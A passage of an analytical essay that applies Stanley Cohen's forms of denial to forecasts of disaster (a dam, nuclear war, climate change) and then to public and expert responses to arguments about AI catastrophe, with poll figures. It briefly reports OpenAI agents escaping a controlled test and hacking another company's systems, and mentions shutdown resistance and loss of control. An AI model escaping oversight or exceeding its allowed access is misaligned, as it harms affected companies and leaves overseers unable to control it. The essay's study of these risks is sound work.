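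Other competent engineers might put the chance at 3 or 20 per cent, so it is less clear what the man is supposed to accept. He is also more than a bystander, because he lives in the area that would flood, whereas Cohen's newspaper readers in New York and Paris were in no danger from the famine in Somalia.

Successful prevention makes a warning even harder to judge afterwards. Programmers spent years correcting software that stored the year as two digits and might have failed on 1 January 2000. Very little went wrong that day, and people still argue about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the warnings were exaggerated.

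### "It can't happen to us"

Cohen himself discusses some threats that have not yet happened. His chapter on bystanders opens with a prologue headed "It can't happen to us", and he mentions people at high risk of HIV who deny that they are vulnerable. He asks whether such denial is malignant, or benign like the false hopes that keep terminally ill patients going. The answer depends largely on whether the person can do anything about the threat. Someone at risk of HIV can take precautions, so a false sense of safety may kill him, but a dying patient can't use the truth to save herself, though she may want it for other reasons.

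Many victims of the Holocaust had struggled to believe that the murder would reach them, according to Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial institution. Some had received explicit warnings, including one that Elie Wiesel describes in his memoir *Night*. The Hungarian authorities had expelled the foreign Jews from his home town of Sighet, and the Gestapo shot them in a forest in Galicia. One of them, Moshe the Beadle, escaped and came back to warn the town. People thought he wanted pity or had gone mad. Wiesel asked his father to sell everything and leave for Palestine while it was still possible, but his father said he was too old to start again. In the spring of 1944, the Germans and their Hungarian helpers deported the Jews of Sighet to Auschwitz.

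Moshe's neighbours refused to believe in a massacre that had already happened, which is ordinary literal denial. But someone could have believed his whole account and still doubted that the same thing would happen in Sighet, since this was a forecast, which depended on what the Germans intended and how soon they would lose the war. Wiesel's father gave a different kind of answer, about how hard leaving would be for him.

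Hindsight makes it easy to be unfair to people who did not believe a warning. Yad Vashem holds that nobody could have foreseen the scale of the destruction, and that the Holocaust developed in stages from an attempt to push Jews out of public life. If so, a German Jew who said in 1934 that there would be no mass murder was at most underestimating a danger, because there was not yet a plan for him to deny. People also remember warnings that came true much better than those that came to nothing, which makes disbelief look more foolish than it usually is.

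### The language of nuclear war

Cohen's main example of denial about a future event is the nuclear arms race. He wrote that people had constructed "an entire language of denial" to avoid thinking about the unthinkable, and he classed it as a mixture of official lying and cultural evasion.

Carol Cohn had described this language from the inside in *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (1987). In the summer of 1984 she was one of 48 college teachers at a two-week workshop on nuclear strategy. The lecturers were civilians who moved between universities, think tanks and government, working out how to deter or fight a nuclear war. Cohn then stayed for a year at their university centre to find out how they could think as they did.

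They spoke of "clean bombs", which release more of their energy as blast and less as radiation. A "countervalue attack" meant burning cities. A "surgically clean" strike would supposedly destroy the enemy's weapons and little else, though American government estimates of the deaths ranged from 2 million to 50 million. Cohn liked many of the men who talked this way and found them decent and humorous. The more she used their language, the less nuclear war frightened her, and she could go for days without thinking about the people the weapons would burn.

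Cohn's explanation partly concerns bystanders who are also possible victims. The experts' vocabulary describes nuclear war from the standpoint of those who would launch the weapons, so people who speak it have no occasion to think of themselves as its victims. In her account, strategists could know that they would die in such a war and still spend the day discussing it as planners.

This differs from calling torture "moderate physical pressure". B'Tselem could compare that phrase with men's testimony about what interrogators had done to them. No such comparison was possible for "limited nuclear war", because there had never been a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons. Cohn therefore came to doubt that blunter words would change much. She argued that the phrase described a model in which leaders stay calm, know exactly what has hit them, can still communicate and reply in proportion.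 Anyone disputing the phrase had to dispute those assumptions.

A passage by the columnist Charles Krauthammer puzzled Cohn until she noticed that he was counting missiles. He imagined a world in which every missile carries a single warhead. Destroying a missile in its silo takes about two warheads, so an attacker uses up two missiles for each one he destroys and "ends up worse off than the aggressed". If each side has 1,000 missiles and the attacker fires all of his, he destroys about 500 and has none left. With ten warheads on each missile, the attacker has the advantage, because one missile can destroy five. Cohn objected that in the first case a thousand nuclear explosions have devastated the other country, while the attacker's is untouched.

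Cohn is right that no ordinary person would call the attacker worse off. But the calculation is only meant to show whether a surprise attack could disarm the enemy. The country attacked still has 500 missiles to fire at the attacker's cities, which is a good reason not to attack. Counting missiles becomes a way of avoiding the subject only if people forget that they left the cities out. Cohn's account of her own year suggests that this is easy to forget, though it is one person's account of one centre. A strategist who stays calm may also be better at preventing a war.

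Too much fear can also be a problem. *Scared stiff* (1986), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned that anti-nuclear campaigners had numbed many people with their "bombing run" tactics, and recommended appeals to anger, love, hope and action instead. As advice to campaigners, it doesn't prove that the numbing occurred, but it fits the German surveys in which people who avoided thinking about climate change were more anxious. People who believe a warning about their own city may avoid the subject because they fear for themselves, a reason that readers of news from Somalia don't have.

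### Whether anyone can deny the future

There is a simple argument that the word "denial" doesn't apply to forecasts at all:

1. To be in denial about something, a person must know it, or at least have the means of knowing it.
2. Nobody can know that the dam will fail, because it may not.
3. So nobody can be in denial about the dam's failing.

Under Cohen's strict rule, the one behind the denial paradox, a person can deny only what he already knows. A man who lives below a dam does not know what will happen over the next twenty years, so "You're in denial, that dam is going to collapse" seems a bad accusation, even if the dam later collapses.

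But the cracks in the dam, the seepage readings and the records of what happened to similar dams already exist. The man can deny them in all three of the ways Cohen describes.

| Form | About a past massacre | About the dam |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | "Nobody was killed there" | "There aren't any cracks" |
| Interpretive | "It was a battle" | "That's just weathering" |
| Implicatory | "There's nothing I can do" | "Repairs wouldn't help" |

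He can also deny the risk, which exists today even if the flood never comes. The American anthropologist Margaret Mead spoke of danger as already present when she organized a conference on the atmosphere in 1975. Troha (2023), in *Habituated to Denial*, quotes her as asking natural scientists to first make their statements about "the present state of danger" credible to each other, because she thought they could not otherwise hope to convince politicians or the public.

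Mele's account of self-deception needs a small change to fit this case, because it requires the belief to be false. If the man ignores the cracks because he doesn't want to move, and the dam then holds, his belief that it would hold was true, so by Mele's conditions he didn't deceive himself about that. But he did deceive himself in believing that the risk was negligible, if the evidence he had pointed clearly to a 10 per cent risk.

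The word "clearly" in the reply is hard to apply to an event that has never happened. Engineers can count how many old dams have failed, but nobody has a set of similar worlds in which to count nuclear wars. The probability of an unprecedented event is therefore a judgement, and two honest people may start with very different estimates. Suppose one puts a threat at 50 per cent and the other at 1 per cent, and both then learn something that is ten times as likely if the threat is real. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, the first should move to 91 per cent and the second to only 9. A second piece of evidence of the same strength takes them to 99 and about 50. The second person is revising correctly throughout and so is never in denial, even when the two estimates are 91 and 9 per cent.

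McDermott (2021) applied this kind of reasoning to climate sceptics. He gave imaginary sceptics various starting beliefs and calculated what they ought to conclude from the temperature record if they revised those beliefs rationally. Most ended up close to mainstream estimates, and only those who began with extreme confidence did not. So most real sceptics either started out extremely sure, distrust the data, or don't revise their beliefs in this way. But McDermott's sceptics had more than a century of measurements. There is much weaker evidence about a catastrophe that would happen only once and hasn't happened yet, so honest disagreement about it can last a long time.

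Experts may make it last even longer. Mead warned that political interests would seize on disagreements among scientists, and that the scientists themselves would exaggerate to win, some predicting doom and their more conservative opponents promising technological bliss. An outsider who hears both can reasonably say he doesn't know what the risk is, but he has less reason to conclude that there is none, because that is also a confident estimate.

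### How climate writers divided the objections

Climate change is the threat to which writers have most often applied categories like Cohen's. One early scheme comes from Rahmstorf (2005), in *The climate sceptics*, which first appeared in German in 2004. Stefan Rahmstorf, a climate scientist in Potsdam, distinguished three camps, whose definitions SourceWatch's *Stefan Rahmstorf* quotes:

- Trend sceptics deny that the world is warming.
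- Attribution sceptics accept the warming but think that its causes are natural.
- Impact sceptics think that it is harmless or even beneficial.

In Cohen's terms, trend and attribution scepticism are literal denial, if they are denial at all. Impact scepticism is closest to interpretive denial. Rahmstorf observed that the different kinds of sceptics sometimes argued fiercely with each other in internet forums, so at least some of them were not just adopting any argument that would excuse them.

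Of the three, only impact scepticism is mainly about the future. Thermometers have recorded the warming, and physicists can test explanations of it against measurements. Climate change is therefore partly a documented fact, like the camp at Mauthausen, and partly a forecast, like the dam's collapse. Cohen's terms may suit it well because part of it is documented, so their fit with climate change doesn't show how well they suit a threat that is entirely in the future.

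Rahmstorf's scheme also has no place for someone who accepts the warming, its human cause and its dangers, but opposes doing much about it. Lamb, Mattioli, Levi and colleagues (2020), in *Discourses of climate delay*, filled this gap with a list of twelve arguments under four headings:

- Redirect responsibility: individuals should change their own habits, other countries emit more, or they would take advantage of our sacrifice.
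- Push non-transformative solutions: new technology will solve the problem, fossil fuels are becoming cleaner, ambitious targets are enough, or governments should offer only incentives and never restrictions.
- Emphasize the downsides: the policy would hurt the poor or threaten people's standard of living, or it isn't yet good enough to adopt.
- Surrender: real change is impossible, or it is already too late.

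Cohen would count most of these as implicatory denial. The Norwegians Norgaard studied were using the first heading when they called their country "a little land". But Lamb and colleagues grouped the arguments by their effect, which is to delay action, and an argument that delays action can still be correct. In *How discourses of delay are used to slow climate action*, their summary for Carbon Brief, they said that all the arguments contain "a grain of truth" and probably wouldn't work otherwise. Some contain more truth than that. A tax on heating fuel, for example, can hurt poor households if the government doesn't compensate them.

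Two replies pressed this point. Pflieger and De Pryck (2023), in *Contextualizing discourses of climate delay*, stressed that the same argument has to be judged in its context. Stern (2020), in *Well-meaning discourses of climate delay*, pointed out that supporters of climate action also cause delay, for example by insisting on transformational change and refusing incremental steps. Lamb and Mattila (2025), in *Intent in climate delay discourses*, acknowledge that interest groups may use an argument to weaken climate policy while citizens use it to express a legitimate concern, and look for ways to tell the difference. An oil company that shows concern for poor households only after a fuel tax is proposed is more suspect than a pensioner who can't pay for her heating.

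Troha's example of implicatory denial is a claim by Sultan al-Jaber, the head of Abu Dhabi's national oil company, who presided over the 2023 United Nations climate conference in Dubai. Before the conference, he claimed that "no science" showed that phasing out fossil fuels would keep warming to 1.5 degrees. Troha grants that this is true in one sense, since the world would very likely pass 1.5 degrees even if it stopped using fossil fuels immediately. But that is a poor reason to keep using them, because two degrees of warming would do less harm than three.

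Cohen's earlier work supplies the term "moral panic", which people can apply to a response they think is too large for the threat, just as they can call one they think is too small "denial". Neither term helps to establish how large the threat is. Brisman and South (2015), in *New "Folk Devils," Denials and Climate Change*, use both ideas, arguing that organized contrarians have tried to turn climate scientists into "folk devils", the villains of a moral panic.

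### From "it isn't happening" to "it won't work"

Forum Vies Mobiles' *Twelve discourses of climate delay in the transport sector*, by members of the group that listed the arguments for delay, said that a subtler discourse had replaced outright denial. Later counts of contrarian claims partly support this.

In 2021 Travis Coan and colleagues published a computer model that sorts such claims by type. They ran it on about 250,000 documents published by conservative think tanks and contrarian blogs from 1998 to 2020. Attacks on climate science and scientists were common throughout, while attacks on climate policy and renewable energy became more common. In January 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published a similar analysis of the transcripts of about 12,000 YouTube videos from 96 channels that had promoted climate denial.

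| Claim | Share in 2018 | Share in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The world isn't warming, or humans aren't the cause | 65% | 30% |
| Climate science or the climate movement is unreliable | 23% | 35% |
| The solutions won't work | 9% | 30% |

Most of the few remaining claims were that the effects would be harmless or good. The share of claims casting doubt on solutions more than tripled in five years, but in 2023 the largest group was still claims about the people giving the warning. A study of five million Twitter posts from 2022 found that more than half of the contrarian claims attacked scientists, activists or other people involved.

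These figures are shares, so literal denial's share on YouTube could have fallen because contrarians made more claims of other kinds. The channels also had a financial reason to move away from literal denial. In October 2021 Google announced that it would stop placing advertisements on content denying that the climate is warming or that humans are causing it, while a video calling wind power useless could still earn money. By 2023 there was also more policy to argue about. Some of the claims that solutions won't work must be true, although the Center calls them all part of a "new denial". Literal denial has not disappeared either. In September 2025 President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that climate change was the "greatest con job ever perpetrated on the world".

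### What three small discounts can do

The dam shows how differently people can object to the same forecast and still reach the same decision. Suppose that the town has to decide whether to strengthen it. All the figures are invented, and the money is in millions of pounds:

- *p*, the chance that the dam fails if the town does nothing, is 10 per cent.
- *r*, the share of that risk which the work would remove, is 20 per cent.
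- *L*, the loss if the dam fails, is 1,000.
- *C*, the cost of the work, is 5.

The town should act if *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *C*. The expected benefit is 0.1 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 20, four times the cost.

At the council meeting, the mayor says that the dam is sound and that the chance of failure is more like 0.1 per cent, which reduces the benefit to 0.2. A builder who owns land by the river accepts the 10 per cent but says that a failure would only flood some fields and cellars, for a loss of 20, which makes the benefit 0.4. An elderly councillor accepts both the danger and the loss but thinks that the work would remove only 1 per cent of the risk, which makes the benefit 1. The mayor disputes the facts (roughly, literal denial), the builder disputes what a failure would amount to (interpretive denial), and the councillor disputes whether anything would help (implicatory denial). Any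 one of these objections is enough to stop the work.

The treasurer doesn't go nearly so far. She thinks the engineers are slightly too pessimistic and halves each of their figures, to a 5 per cent chance, a 10 per cent reduction and a loss of 500. Nobody would accuse her of denial over any one of these changes. But the benefit is now 0.05 × 0.1 × 500 = 2.5, which is half the cost, so she also votes against the work. Even if she cut each figure by only 40 per cent, the benefit would be about 4.3, still less than the cost.

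Mild exaggeration can distort the result just as much in the other direction. A campaigner who doubles all three figures gets a benefit of 160 and could justify spending thirty times what the engineers propose. If the loss is large enough, action is justified even at the mayor's probability of 0.1 per cent. A loss of a million, for example, gives an expected benefit of 200. People who distrust arguments about enormous catastrophes often do so because anyone can win the argument by making the catastrophe bigger.

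The sum also leaves out blame, which interpretive denial can shift without lowering *L*. If the owners of the dam call its collapse "an act of God" when the real cause would be negligence, the same number of people drown, but the owners no longer seem to be at fault. The sum doesn't include whose duty it is to pay, which many implicatory denials are about, or whether it is fair that people in the valley bear a risk so that people in the hills can have cheap water. It also measures deaths and ruined carpets in the same unit.

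Any of the lower figures may be correct. The mayor may have read a newer inspection report, the builder may know how the valley drains, and the councillor may have spent his career repairing dams. To find out whether they are avoiding something, the town could ask each of them how they reached their figure and what would change it. If the mayor's estimate stays at 0.1 per cent after divers find a new crack, or if he has quietly insured his own house against flooding, his neighbours have reason to be suspicious. The treasurer is harder to judge, but she could show that she is simply cautious by also halving the estimates for projects she likes, such as the new swimming pool.

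## How the public responds to arguments about AI catastrophe

The argument that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe is like the engineers' warning about the dam, except that there are no earlier failures to count. It has four steps:

1. AI systems much more capable than today's are coming, perhaps within years.
2. People may lose control of them.
3. The harm could then be vast and impossible to undo.
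4. So people should act now to prevent it.

People object to every step, and their objections can take any of Cohen's forms.

| What people say | Step they dispute | Nearest of Cohen's forms |
|---|---|---|
| "AI has hit a wall" | 1 | Literal |
| "No AI has ever got out of anyone's control" | 2 | Literal |
| "It only predicts the next word" | 1 or 2 | Interpretive |
| "It's only a tool" | 2 | Interpretive |
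| "It's all hype" | Any of the first three | Literal or interpretive |
| "If we don't build it, China will" | 4 | Implicatory |
| "There's nothing I can do about it" | 4 | Implicatory |

"It's all hype" is hard to place because people mean different things by it. Some are disputing a fact: they mean that the systems can't do what the companies claim. Others may think that the systems work well but that companies talk about danger to make their products sound powerful, which gives the warnings a different meaning. No published study appears to have sorted responses to AI by Cohen's forms, so the assignments in the table are untested, and two people could easily classify the same remark differently.

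Cohen's terms fit best when something has already happened. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* recounts how OpenAI revealed in the summer of 2026 that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. "They made that up" would be literal denial. "That was just a badly built test" would be interpretive denial, and may be partly right. "The companies will sort it out" would be implicatory denial. But someone could accept the whole story and still doubt that a later system will do much worse, because that claim is a forecast.

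Most public argument about AI catastrophe seems to concern forecasts of this kind. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down what guests said on Lex Fridman's interview podcast into facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. They paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones, and judged that the two contradicted each other in 82 per cent of the 9,182 pairs. The two sides disagreed about what will happen and what causes what, but rarely about current facts.

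One of the pairs is Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist. Both computer scientists regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can do now. LeCun expects everyone to have an AI assistant that blocks manipulation by other AIs, as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy thinks controlling AI permanently would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a century or more. Podcast guests are not a sample of the public, but listeners repeat their arguments. LeCun's position is not literal denial, because he disputes no established fact.

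### What Americans tell pollsters

Most of the recent figures come from the United States in September 2026, when AI catastrophe was in the news. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and publicly accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, estimated a more than 10 per cent chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade.

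Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports the results. Ipsos surveyed 1,277 adults for Reuters over four days ending on 20 September. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed on 30 September. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a YouGov survey of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News in October 2025.

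| What it measures | Question (paraphrased) | Answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | 53% somewhat or very likely | SmarterArticles |
| Belief | How great is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate | The Blaze |
| Belief | Are you concerned that future AI could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 25% not so or not at all | Quinnipiac University Poll |
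| Reading | Which worries you more, people using AI to harm humanity or AI agents doing it themselves? | 52% people, 33% AI agents | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Rules | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows them down? | 86% yes, 9% no | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Rules | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad | The Straits Times |
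| Rules | Should AI development pause or continue? | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know | The Blaze |

Few Americans flatly reject the danger. In the Quinnipiac poll only 11 per cent were "not concerned at all" about human survival, and some of them may accept the risk without worrying about it. The figures for belief are also imprecise, because a person who puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent can reasonably be "somewhat concerned", and one respondent may call a risk "moderate" that another would call "significant". The three questions differ too much to show whether belief rose between October 2025 and September 2026.

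The September news seems to have changed general attitudes to AI very little. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 per cent had followed news of the companies' calls for a slowdown, but the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society had risen only from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent, a change small enough to be chance. Quinnipiac found that 53 per cent expected AI to do them more harm than good, little changed since March.

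Quinnipiac made respondents choose whether they worried more about people or about AI agents, so the 52 per cent who chose people may also worry about AI agents, even if their answer seems to treat AI as "only a tool". When CBS News asked about AI models acting on their own to harm people, most respondents were worried, according to *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Seeing AI as a tool is also little comfort to somebody who expects a terrorist to use it. In Cohen's terms, that person interprets the danger differently but doesn't minimise it.

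People may also think that AI threatens the world more than it threatens them. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27 per cent of American workers worry that technology could make their own jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier but far below the 73 per cent of adults who are concerned about human survival. In the German climate surveys, answers denying danger to the world and answers denying danger to oneself formed separate groups, and something similar may be happening here. But many of the 73 per cent are only somewhat concerned about a distant possibility, and some workers, such as plumbers, may have good reason to think their jobs are safe for now.

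Support for rules is broad, but it falls as the measures get tougher. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 47 per cent of respondents wanted companies to slow down and 30 per cent wanted them to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters chose mandatory safety standards whenever that was an option. The Institute is an advocacy group and wrote the alternatives, but Quinnipiac's 86 per cent is consistent with its finding. Telling a pollster that companies should follow rules doesn't commit respondents to anything, though, so these answers show more clearly that people accept the fourth step for others than that they accept it for themselves.

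There is much less evidence about what people do. Pollsters measure AI use more often than any other activity. In March 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 51 per cent had used AI to research something, up from 37 per cent in April 2025, while the share who said they had never used it fell from 33 to 27 per cent. Figures on how many people have written to a politician about AI, joined a protest or given money to a campaign would better show whether people act on their fears.

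### What two percentages can prove

Commentators often compare two of these figures and conclude that the public is not facing what it believes. SmarterArticles observes that more than half of Americans think machines may destroy them, and that the same population goes to work and uses the machines. Any explanation of this behavior should start with a simple calculation of how many people both hold the belief and use the machines.

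If *A* per cent of people hold one view and *B* per cent hold another, the share who hold both is at least *A* + *B* − 100 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *A* and *B*. For example, if 40 per cent of voters worry about an AI catastrophe and 5 per cent call AI the country's most important problem, between 0 and 5 per cent do both, so between 35 and 40 per cent worry about a catastrophe without calling AI the most important problem.

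People who don't name AI as the most important problem are not necessarily in denial. The question allows only one answer, and a voter with a sick child may choose healthcare while believing that AI is dangerous. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were voters' top issues before the 2026 midterm elections. It is fairer to ask about each problem separately, as the Pew Research Center (2026) did in April, when 73 per cent called the affordability of healthcare "a very big problem". But Pew published trends for only thirteen problems, which include climate change but not AI, so those trends can't show that people rank AI low.

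The real figures from Public First allow a better test, because the same respondents answered both questions. In total, 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, while 48 per cent wanted a pause. So between 15 and 52 per cent of Americans saw such a risk without supporting a pause. At the low end, they could all be among the 22 per cent who didn't know what they thought about a pause. The 37 per cent who thought the risk significant or destruction almost certain could all have wanted a pause.

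In the Quinnipiac poll, 73 per cent of respondents were concerned about human survival and 86 per cent supported safety standards. At least 59 per cent of respondents, or about four in five of those concerned, must therefore have given both answers. This is evidence against widespread implicatory denial, at least where laws are the remedy.

Some people both fear AI and use it, but this is less damning than SmarterArticles suggests. If Quinnipiac's figures from March and September had held at the same time, at least 24 per cent of Americans would have been both concerned about human survival and using AI for research. Cohen would ask what their use has to do with the danger. One person asking for help with an email has almost no effect on whether anybody builds an uncontrollable system, although millions of paying customers together help finance the companies. A person can also support a law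 restricting a product and keep using the product until the law passes, as many drivers do with fuel taxes.

### People who accept the danger and feel stuck

Some people see a danger and do nothing about it. In *Risk Denial in the Age of AI*, Meier, Fragnière and Dubosson (2026) interviewed 13 people from finance, technology, public administration and civil society. Each participant read a story about one of three invented crises: a social crisis set off by a discriminatory algorithm, a leak of sensitive personal data, or a blackout caused by an AI system meant to relieve an energy shortage. They then read a newspaper headline on the same subject. The researchers asked about their attitudes before the story, after it and after the headline.

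The researchers expected to find people denying the risks. Instead, most participants recognized at least some of them, including manipulation and job losses, but felt that AI's advance was inevitable. "Why expend the effort?" one asked. On a ten-point scale, average agreement that AI companies need stricter regulation rose from 8.25 to 9.42 after the story. The study had 13 participants, no control group and only frightening stories, so it can't show how common this resignation is. It also tested responses to a blackout, which is far less severe than human extinction.

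In Cohen's terms, "Why expend the effort?" is implicatory denial, because it accepts the problem but rejects the idea that anything would help. It may also be right, as Marit was nearly right about one household's effect on the climate. Meier and colleagues are quicker to attribute people's views to bias. They give the example of a participant who expected AI mainly to help with work and saw no great risk in it, which they class as optimism bias. Another participant preferred paying a person, rather than a machine, to think about a project, and they class this as status quo bias. But the first participant may have had a safe job, and the second may have correctly judged that a person would do better work.

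PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt in AI development, lists further obstacles in *The difficult psychology of existential risk*. People fear ridicule for raising the subject, feel too small to affect it, or compartmentalise it and carry on with their day. This resembles what Norgaard saw in Bygdaby, where the rules of conversation limited climate change to small talk. PauseAI tells readers that they can write letters, protest, donate or join, and that these actions have a real impact. A resigned person most needs evidence that the actions work, which a list of psychological defences doesn't provide.

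### The charge of "AI denialism"

Several writers have accused the public, or the journalists who inform it, of denying what is happening with AI. One is Louis Rosenberg, the chief executive of an AI company, in his Big Think essay *The rise of AI denialism*. He wrote that AI keeps improving at a stunning pace, yet the public has latched onto the idea that it is stalling, that its output is "slop" and that the boom is a bubble. He thinks society is entering denial, the first stage of grief, because humans may soon lose "cognitive supremacy".

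In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk finds three kinds of denialist article in respected American news outlets.

The first dismisses AI as incompetent. Mounk calls this plainly wrong, though he admits that when he asks a chatbot to find a half-remembered quotation, it often invents one. This dismissal is the closest of the three to literal denial and the easiest to check, since anyone can give a system a task and see how it does. But AI changes so quickly that a fair judgement may be wrong within a year, so anyone who accuses a critic of denial has to compare the critic's claim with the systems that existed when the critic made it.

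The second kind is the claim that AI is just a "stochastic parrot", a machine that strings words together by statistics without understanding them. Mounk accepts that chatbots work by predicting the next word, but replies that a system that does in seconds what took skilled people weeks will change the world regardless of how it works. That is a good answer to anyone who uses the phrase to reject the first step of the catastrophe argument. But how a system works might still matter to the second step, since it could affect whether the system pursues goals its makers didn't intend.

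Mounk's charge of denial is weakest against the third kind of article, which says that AI's effect on the economy will be small. He grants that the promised productivity gains have not yet appeared, and that earlier inventions created new kinds of jobs to replace the old ones. He writes that whether this will happen again "remains at best an open question", so someone who answers it differently from him is not in denial.

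Mounk admits that he, too, finds it hard to act on what he knows. Most articles in *Persuasion*, the magazine he publishes, don't touch on AI, and those that do often attract few readers. He is much like the student who left Oxfam's letter on the fridge. He also gives some ordinary reasons for not doing more, including that he is not a programmer and doesn't know whom to ask.

Rosenberg and Mounk mainly defend the first step, that AI is powerful and important, and Mounk thinks it could free people from hard toil as well as make them obsolete. Some people who fear a catastrophe expect dislike of AI to turn into disbelief in its abilities, because people are glad to hear that something they hate doesn't work. Arguments about catastrophe would then fail with people who think AI is stupid. This could happen, and there are already examples. But in the YouGov survey, 63 per cent thought AI was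 likely to become too advanced for humans to control, so most of the public don't seem to think it is useless.

Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) applies the charge of denial to AI catastrophe. It distinguishes sceptics, who question how likely or severe the danger is or whether safety research is worth the money, from "AI Risk Deniers", who reject any concern about AI risk, even about systems already in use. Yampolskiy wants people to call out such denialism as they would in history or medicine. Hardly anybody fits his definition of a denier, and even LeCun does not, because he expects attacks by AI systems but thinks defences will keep up.

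### The replies

The linguist Emily Bender, who helped to coin the phrase "stochastic parrots", says in *Resistance Isn't Denialism* (2026) that the label "denialism" lets people dismiss opponents of AI as frightened or badly informed. She writes that she and others are rejecting the terms of the debate, including the assumptions that "AI" is a single thing and that it is inevitable, to draw attention to present harms such as data centres, artists' stolen work and the devaluing of labour.

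Bender's claim is interpretive in form, because she accepts that the systems exist but disputes what to call them and what they are for. But she doesn't use it to excuse inaction, and she supports rules that would "bring these companies to heel". She and Yampolskiy might vote for some of the same laws. Her reply is less persuasive as an answer to Mounk's first group, because anyone who writes that chatbots can't do something they can do is mistaken, whatever they think of the companies.

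The lawyer Richard Stevens makes a more technical complaint in Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?*. He points out that Rosenberg names none of the pundits he criticizes and shifts from denialism, the rejection of established facts, to denial as a reaction to grief. In Stevens's view, "LLMs are fake; nobody uses them" would be denialism because anyone can show that it is false, while "The boom is a bubble" is a disputed prediction about investment. Because anger is one of the stages of grief, Rosenberg could also take an angry reply as confirmation that he was right, which is an old complaint against psychoanalysts.

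People who think the fear of AI is excessive can also try to discredit the opposing view by explaining where it came from. Fortune (2025) reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a billion-dollar network that he said rich donors had funded. PauseAI explains disbelief similarly, arguing that people think the warnings are hype or the work of a cult because that is comforting to believe. It also admits that these beliefs are plausible, because companies often lie, AI companies employ many of the people who work on safety, and billionaires do finance some of the research. Neither Sacks's explanation nor PauseAI's helps to decide whether AI is dangerous, since donors may have spread a correct warning and a comforting belief may be true.

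The 2025 philosophy paper *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* takes the better approach of reconstructing three objections common in the popular press and testing whether they hold up. It deliberately ignores who made the objections and whether those people believed every step.

### Why the climate comparison is weaker

Accusations of AI denialism get much of their force from the comparison with climate change, where the word "denier" is familiar and often deserved. There is much less evidence for AI catastrophe. Climate scientists have a well-tested account of why carbon dioxide warms the planet, and a temperature record long enough to persuade most of McDermott's imaginary sceptics. The evidence on AI includes tests of what systems can do and incidents such as the escape of OpenAI's agents. But people have not permanently lost control of any system, so someone who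 started out thinking the danger was small has had less reason to change their mind.

Agreement among AI safety researchers is also weaker evidence of a threat than agreement among climatologists. Yampolskiy's paper quotes a definition of sceptics as people who doubt the "scientific consensus of the AI Safety community". But few people choose to work on AI safety if they think AI is safe, whereas climatologists would have plenty to study even if the climate weren't warming. AI researchers as a whole disagree much more.

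PauseAI notes that many people have predicted the end of the world and all of them have been wrong so far, a reason for doubt that climate sceptics can't use in the same way. It is fair to be suspicious of the next prediction at first, but this record is less reassuring than it sounds, because nobody would be alive to observe it if one of the predictions had come true.

The evidence is thin, but not every demand for more is reasonable. Setting impossible expectations is one of the listed tactics of denialism, and a person who won't take the risk seriously until an AI has caused a catastrophe is asking for evidence that would come too late. It is reasonable to ask for evidence about the separate steps in the argument, such as whether systems resist being switched off in careful tests and whether the problem gets worse as they become more capable.

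Honest people can draw very different estimates of the risk from what is known so far. Suppose one woman gives each of the first three steps a 60 per cent chance, assuming the steps before it hold, and takes the third to mean that everybody dies. Her chance of extinction is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent. Her neighbour gives each step 20 per cent and gets 0.8 per cent, though neither has denied a fact. PauseAI argues that a 1 per cent chance of 8 billion deaths should matter as much as the certain deaths of 80 million people. By that reckoning, the neighbour should still act as if 64 million lives were at stake. She might answer that nobody has shown her a measure that would reduce the risk, or that a number made from three guesses is too unreliable to base a policy on, or she might change the subject. A poll would record her as "not so concerned" in all three cases.

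## How AI researchers respond to the same arguments

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites two very different estimates of P(doom), researchers' half-joking name for the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99 per cent, while Yann LeCun puts it below 1 per cent. Both men know the argument well, so ignorance of it can't explain the gap. Other researchers' estimates are spread over almost the whole range between them.

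### What the surveys found

Most of the evidence about researchers' opinions comes from four surveys by AI Impacts, an American research group. Katja Grace led them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Respondents answered the latest in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial outlet Portfolio, summarizes the results.

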